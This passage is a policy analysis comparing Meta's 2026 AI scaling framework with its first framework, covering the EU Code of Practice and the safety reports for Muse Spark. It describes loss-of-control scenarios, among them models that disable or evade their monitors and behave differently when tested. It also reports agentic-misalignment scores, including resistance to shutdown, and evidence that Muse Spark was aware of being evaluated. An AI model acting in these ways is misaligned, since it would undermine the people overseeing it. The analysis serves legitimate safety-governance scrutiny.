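Meta also never agreed to the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it would slow the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

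These objections covered the Code as a whole, so they don't show what Meta thought of its safety chapter. But Meta could have accepted that chapter alone. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. xAI later signed only the safety and security chapter. De Biase's *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Meta had accepted a different EU code, on transparency about AI-generated content.

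Meta refused to sign the Code, but it is still subject to the AI Act, which has required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. Meta therefore had to find its own way to show compliance, and Kroet reported that companies outside the Code could expect more inspections. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

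## 2026: Meta's second framework against the same nine elements

Four months before those powers took effect, Meta replaced the framework that METR had compared. The new one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta announced it the next day alongside Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that security and user protections matter more as AI becomes more capable and more personalised, and it calls the new framework "more rigorous".

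METR's December 2025 comparison covers only Meta's first framework, and METR does not appear to have published another comparison since. The assessments below apply METR's definitions to the second framework, but METR did not make them. By those definitions, Meta would probably keep its credit for all nine elements, although the credit for halting development is debatable.

| Element | What the second framework promises | Compared with the first |
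|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Three risk levels, with loss of control added and some numerical tests | Wider and more exact |
| Model weight security | "Heightened access controls" at the high and critical levels | Less specific about who keeps access |
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards that hold against realistic attackers, including people who retrain open models | Stronger |
| Halting deployment | No deployment until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | Same condition, softer label |
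| Halting development | No further development of a critical model without adequate safeguards | Wider trigger, softer label |
| Capability elicitation | Fine-tuning and well-equipped agents | Much stronger |
| Timing of evaluations | Tests before limited trials and before release | Clearer before release, nothing fixed after it |
| Accountability | Two responsible officers, a reporting channel and published reports | Stronger, but mostly internal |
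| Updating the policy | A review at least every 12 months and a log of changes | Now has a deadline |

### More models and more dangers

The first framework applied only to models that were more capable than the most advanced existing models. A developer slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without ever having to use it. The second framework covers a model if it is likely to outperform either Meta's existing models or the most advanced models in a listed area of risk. It also covers a model that is likely to match one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, or that Meta trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

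Meta also expanded its break-in scenario to include victims whose security is "typical for that class of environment", not just those with the best available defences. Help with attacking an ordinary hospital could now count, provided the attack caused large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

A less noticeable edit fixes much of the moving-baseline problem. Meta still lists only "net new" outcomes, but it now asks whether people could achieve them without access to general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release can no longer remove an outcome from the list. In the cyber scenarios, Meta likewise measures savings in cost and time against a world without frontier AI. But its glossary still lets the control group in an uplift study use existing AI models, so test results could still be measured against the old baseline.

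The largest addition is loss of control, which under Meta's definition means that people have no feasible way of getting control back. Meta doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might follow. It argues that many of the paths to them run through the failure of the same few controls, and it covers two of these: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. It describes four threat scenarios:

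- AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them.
- Models consistently behave differently in tests than they do in use.
- A model disables or corrupts the systems that monitor it.
- A model evades monitoring by adapting its behaviour.

With the first scenario, Meta treats automated AI research as a danger in its own right, as most of its peers already did.

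Testing controls is more practical than guessing how a disaster would end, but it covers only the controls Meta has chosen. The framework sets no threshold for a model copying its own weights out of the company, a model acquiring money and computing power for itself, or the gradual erosion of people's ability to supervise AI. It lists these only as "emerging" concerns.

Radiological and nuclear weapons are in the same category. Meta argues that the main obstacle to nuclear weapons is getting the materials, and that a model can't supply those. The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, since hospitals and industry widely use radioactive sources.

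### "Stop" becomes "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta now rates a model high risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that the model would be "a material factor" in the outcome. In the earlier case of the novice who still needs a trained collaborator for one stage, the model is now high risk because it is clearly a material factor. Nobody has to work out whether the attack would have failed without it.

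A model reaches the critical level if continued development could itself substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for instance because someone might steal the weights or the model might act on its own inside Meta. It also reaches that level if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting. The framework still uses this disputed phrase, but now defines it more loosely to mean that the model must be "an essential controlling factor".

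The prescribed actions also changed, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level.

Meta arguably softened its default. In December METR quoted a sentence from the first framework that promised to "stop development" of a critical model that Meta could not make safe. Meta kept that sentence almost word for word in the second framework but cut the promise to stop. Its table now allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but doesn't define "acceptable". Staff under pressure to finish a model may well respond differently to a rule that starts with "develop" instead of "stop".

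The other reading is that Meta stated more clearly what it had already meant. The first framework let Meta resume work on a dangerous model, or release it, once it had adequate safeguards. The body of the second framework is also stricter than its table. There Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta describes the access restrictions for such a model as "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Meta also dropped the review that had let it add threat scenarios after a critical finding and then move the model down to high.

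The second reading is right for deployment, because the condition for release hasn't changed. For development, the answer depends on whether the table or the body text takes priority, and Meta doesn't say. METR would probably still give the mark, because a rule against continuing without safeguards amounts to a conditional promise to stop, and METR accepted much vaguer wording from Nvidia.

### The cyber test in numbers

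Meta gave no figure for significant uplift in its first framework, but the second includes several numerical thresholds, most of them introduced as examples.

The clearest is for cyberattacks. Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a single, lightly defended target to find a hidden piece of text. The score is pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. This makes the test sensitive, since a model with a 13% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would have a pass@10 of about 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

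Suppose one model scores 60%, 70% and 74% in three categories of challenge. It is below 75% in all of them, so Meta rates it moderate or lower and needs no harder tests. A second model scores 60%, 70% and 80%. One category is enough to make it provisionally high risk, and Meta will not deploy it in the setting under test until it has finished a set of complex challenges. (One line in Meta's list of steps sends models *below* the threshold to the harder tests, but the other steps show that this is a drafting error.)

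The second model's high rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish, in at least one of ten attempts, without setting off any alerts. Working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software would also be enough. Otherwise the model can drop back to moderate. The alert condition is demanding, because a model that completed the whole attack but triggered one alarm would miss that example threshold, even though many real victims don't respond to alarms in time.

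For biology and chemistry, Meta gives no comparable figure for dangerous ability. It compares models with domain experts where it can, and sets numerical targets for the safeguards instead. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons, a model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks on its safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to one question in five and still meet the 80% target. But Meta also requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards are robust.

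The loss-of-control tests begin with a checkpoint. A model passes if, for example, it can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or can pursue a hidden side task without doing much worse at its main one. Meta then tests the model on harder work, such as the research a senior engineer at the company would do. It also measures the model's inclinations, because a model that can deceive a monitor won't necessarily do so.

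### Safeguards for weights that anyone can retrain

The first framework did not require Meta to test whether someone could train away an open model's refusals. Under the second, whenever Meta plans to publish a model's weights or offer fine-tuning, it considers attackers who can do this. For closed products, it assumes that attackers can only prompt the model, using the best known techniques for getting around its safeguards.

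Before an open release, Meta also commits to "domain-specific capability training", which means training the model further in a dangerous subject, such as hacking, to estimate how capable a downloader could make it. Other techniques are optional, including testing a version that never refuses. For tests of agents, Meta promises suitable software and enough computing budget for performance to level off, or for the model to reach the limit of what it can process at once. This largely closes the gap with OpenAI's 2025 policy, though Meta still prepares its tests around tools in the "current ecosystem".

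Taken strictly, these rules would stop Meta from publishing the weights of any model that is high risk before safeguards, unless the safeguards survive retraining, which simple refusals generally would not.

Security for unreleased weights improved less. In its second framework, Meta promises only heightened controls at the high and critical levels, without the first framework's limits on who keeps access. Meta still doesn't specify which attackers those controls should stop, and protection at the critical level still depends on what is "commercially practicable".

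### Named officers, internal checks

The second framework replaces the first's "leadership team" with a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk, who assign each model's risk level and decide whether to deploy it. Meta's board oversees compliance in general. Outsiders now know which posts are responsible, but the Director works under the Chief AI Officer, who has reasons to want models released. Constantin (2026) attributed the comparison in the headline *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* to Meta's own AI chief.

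In April Meta was still developing a channel for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished and with protection from retaliation. All reports would go to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so an employee who suspected either officer of a breach would be reporting to that officer. No outside body checks whether Meta follows the framework.

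The strongest new form of accountability is the preparedness report, which Meta promises to publish "in a timely manner" for each release of a frontier model. Each report will cover Meta's risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for deploying the model, with redactions for trade secrets or legal reasons. Meta will update a report if, for example, it later publishes the weights of a closed model. Meta will share its assessments of risks from models used inside the company only with "relevant authorities", as it judges appropriate.

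The mark Meta gained in December would now need different evidence, because the new framework contains neither of the sentences METR quoted to support it. Meta instead promises a preliminary assessment before it tries a more capable model on a small share of users, and a full assessment before release. This schedule is clearer up to launch, but Meta sets no interval for retesting a model afterwards.

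Meta does now commit to reviewing the framework itself at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that Meta isn't following it. It will publish its reasons for any changes. Anthropic revises its policy far more often. METR's December comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's index lists version 3.0 in February 2026 and version 3.4 as the latest. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly, but it also gives the company more opportunities to loosen a promise.

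### Muse Spark and the first reports

Meta used the second framework in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Meta rated the model high for chemical and biological risks before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. It rated cyber and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower.

The biological and chemical rating suggests that Meta took its new baseline seriously. On tests of the hardest steps towards an attack, Muse Spark scored 66.7 for chemical threats and 50.0 for biological threats, compared with 53.3 and 56.3 for an unnamed open model. Both scored 92.0 for carrying out an operation. Meta rated Muse Spark high even though it could have argued that the model added little to what was already freely available.

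In cybersecurity, Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench on a single attempt. The framework names Cybench as a possible source of simple challenges, and with ten attempts the model may well have passed 75%. It solved none of the ten scenarios in a harder set, CyScenarioBench, which fits the moderate rating.

Muse Spark came closer to Meta's limit for loss of control. Meta's example limit is 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, which measures behaviour such as resisting shutdown in staged situations, and Muse Spark scored 47.7%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta announced the framework on the day it released Muse Spark, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta chose the limit before it knew the score.

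Meta also brought in Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, which found that Muse Spark was aware of being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously observed. This bears directly on Meta's scenario of models that behave differently in tests. Meta followed up and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities or the decision to launch. It acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible. Meta was willing to publish Apollo's finding, which is some evidence that the reports are more than promotion.

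Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that Muse Spark was a closed model, though Mark Zuckerberg promised open ones later. Meta's second report, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, covered a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, and left the risk ratings unchanged. In August, Meta released a small open model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

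Muse Wonder followed in October. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Meta published a model card and said a full report would come later.

The hardest case for the framework is a much larger open model, which Meta released on 15 October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said that it had given the model additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta called the policy it had applied the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so it had apparently renamed or replaced the second framework after six months.

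If Muse Spark Open was high risk before safeguards, as the original Muse Spark was, its release was justified only if the safeguards could withstand retraining. Meta had also relied on monitoring to make the original safe, and it can't monitor downloaded copies. Meta doesn't say in the announcement whether anyone tried to remove the safeguards by retraining the model. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon", but anyone could download the weights before that report is published.
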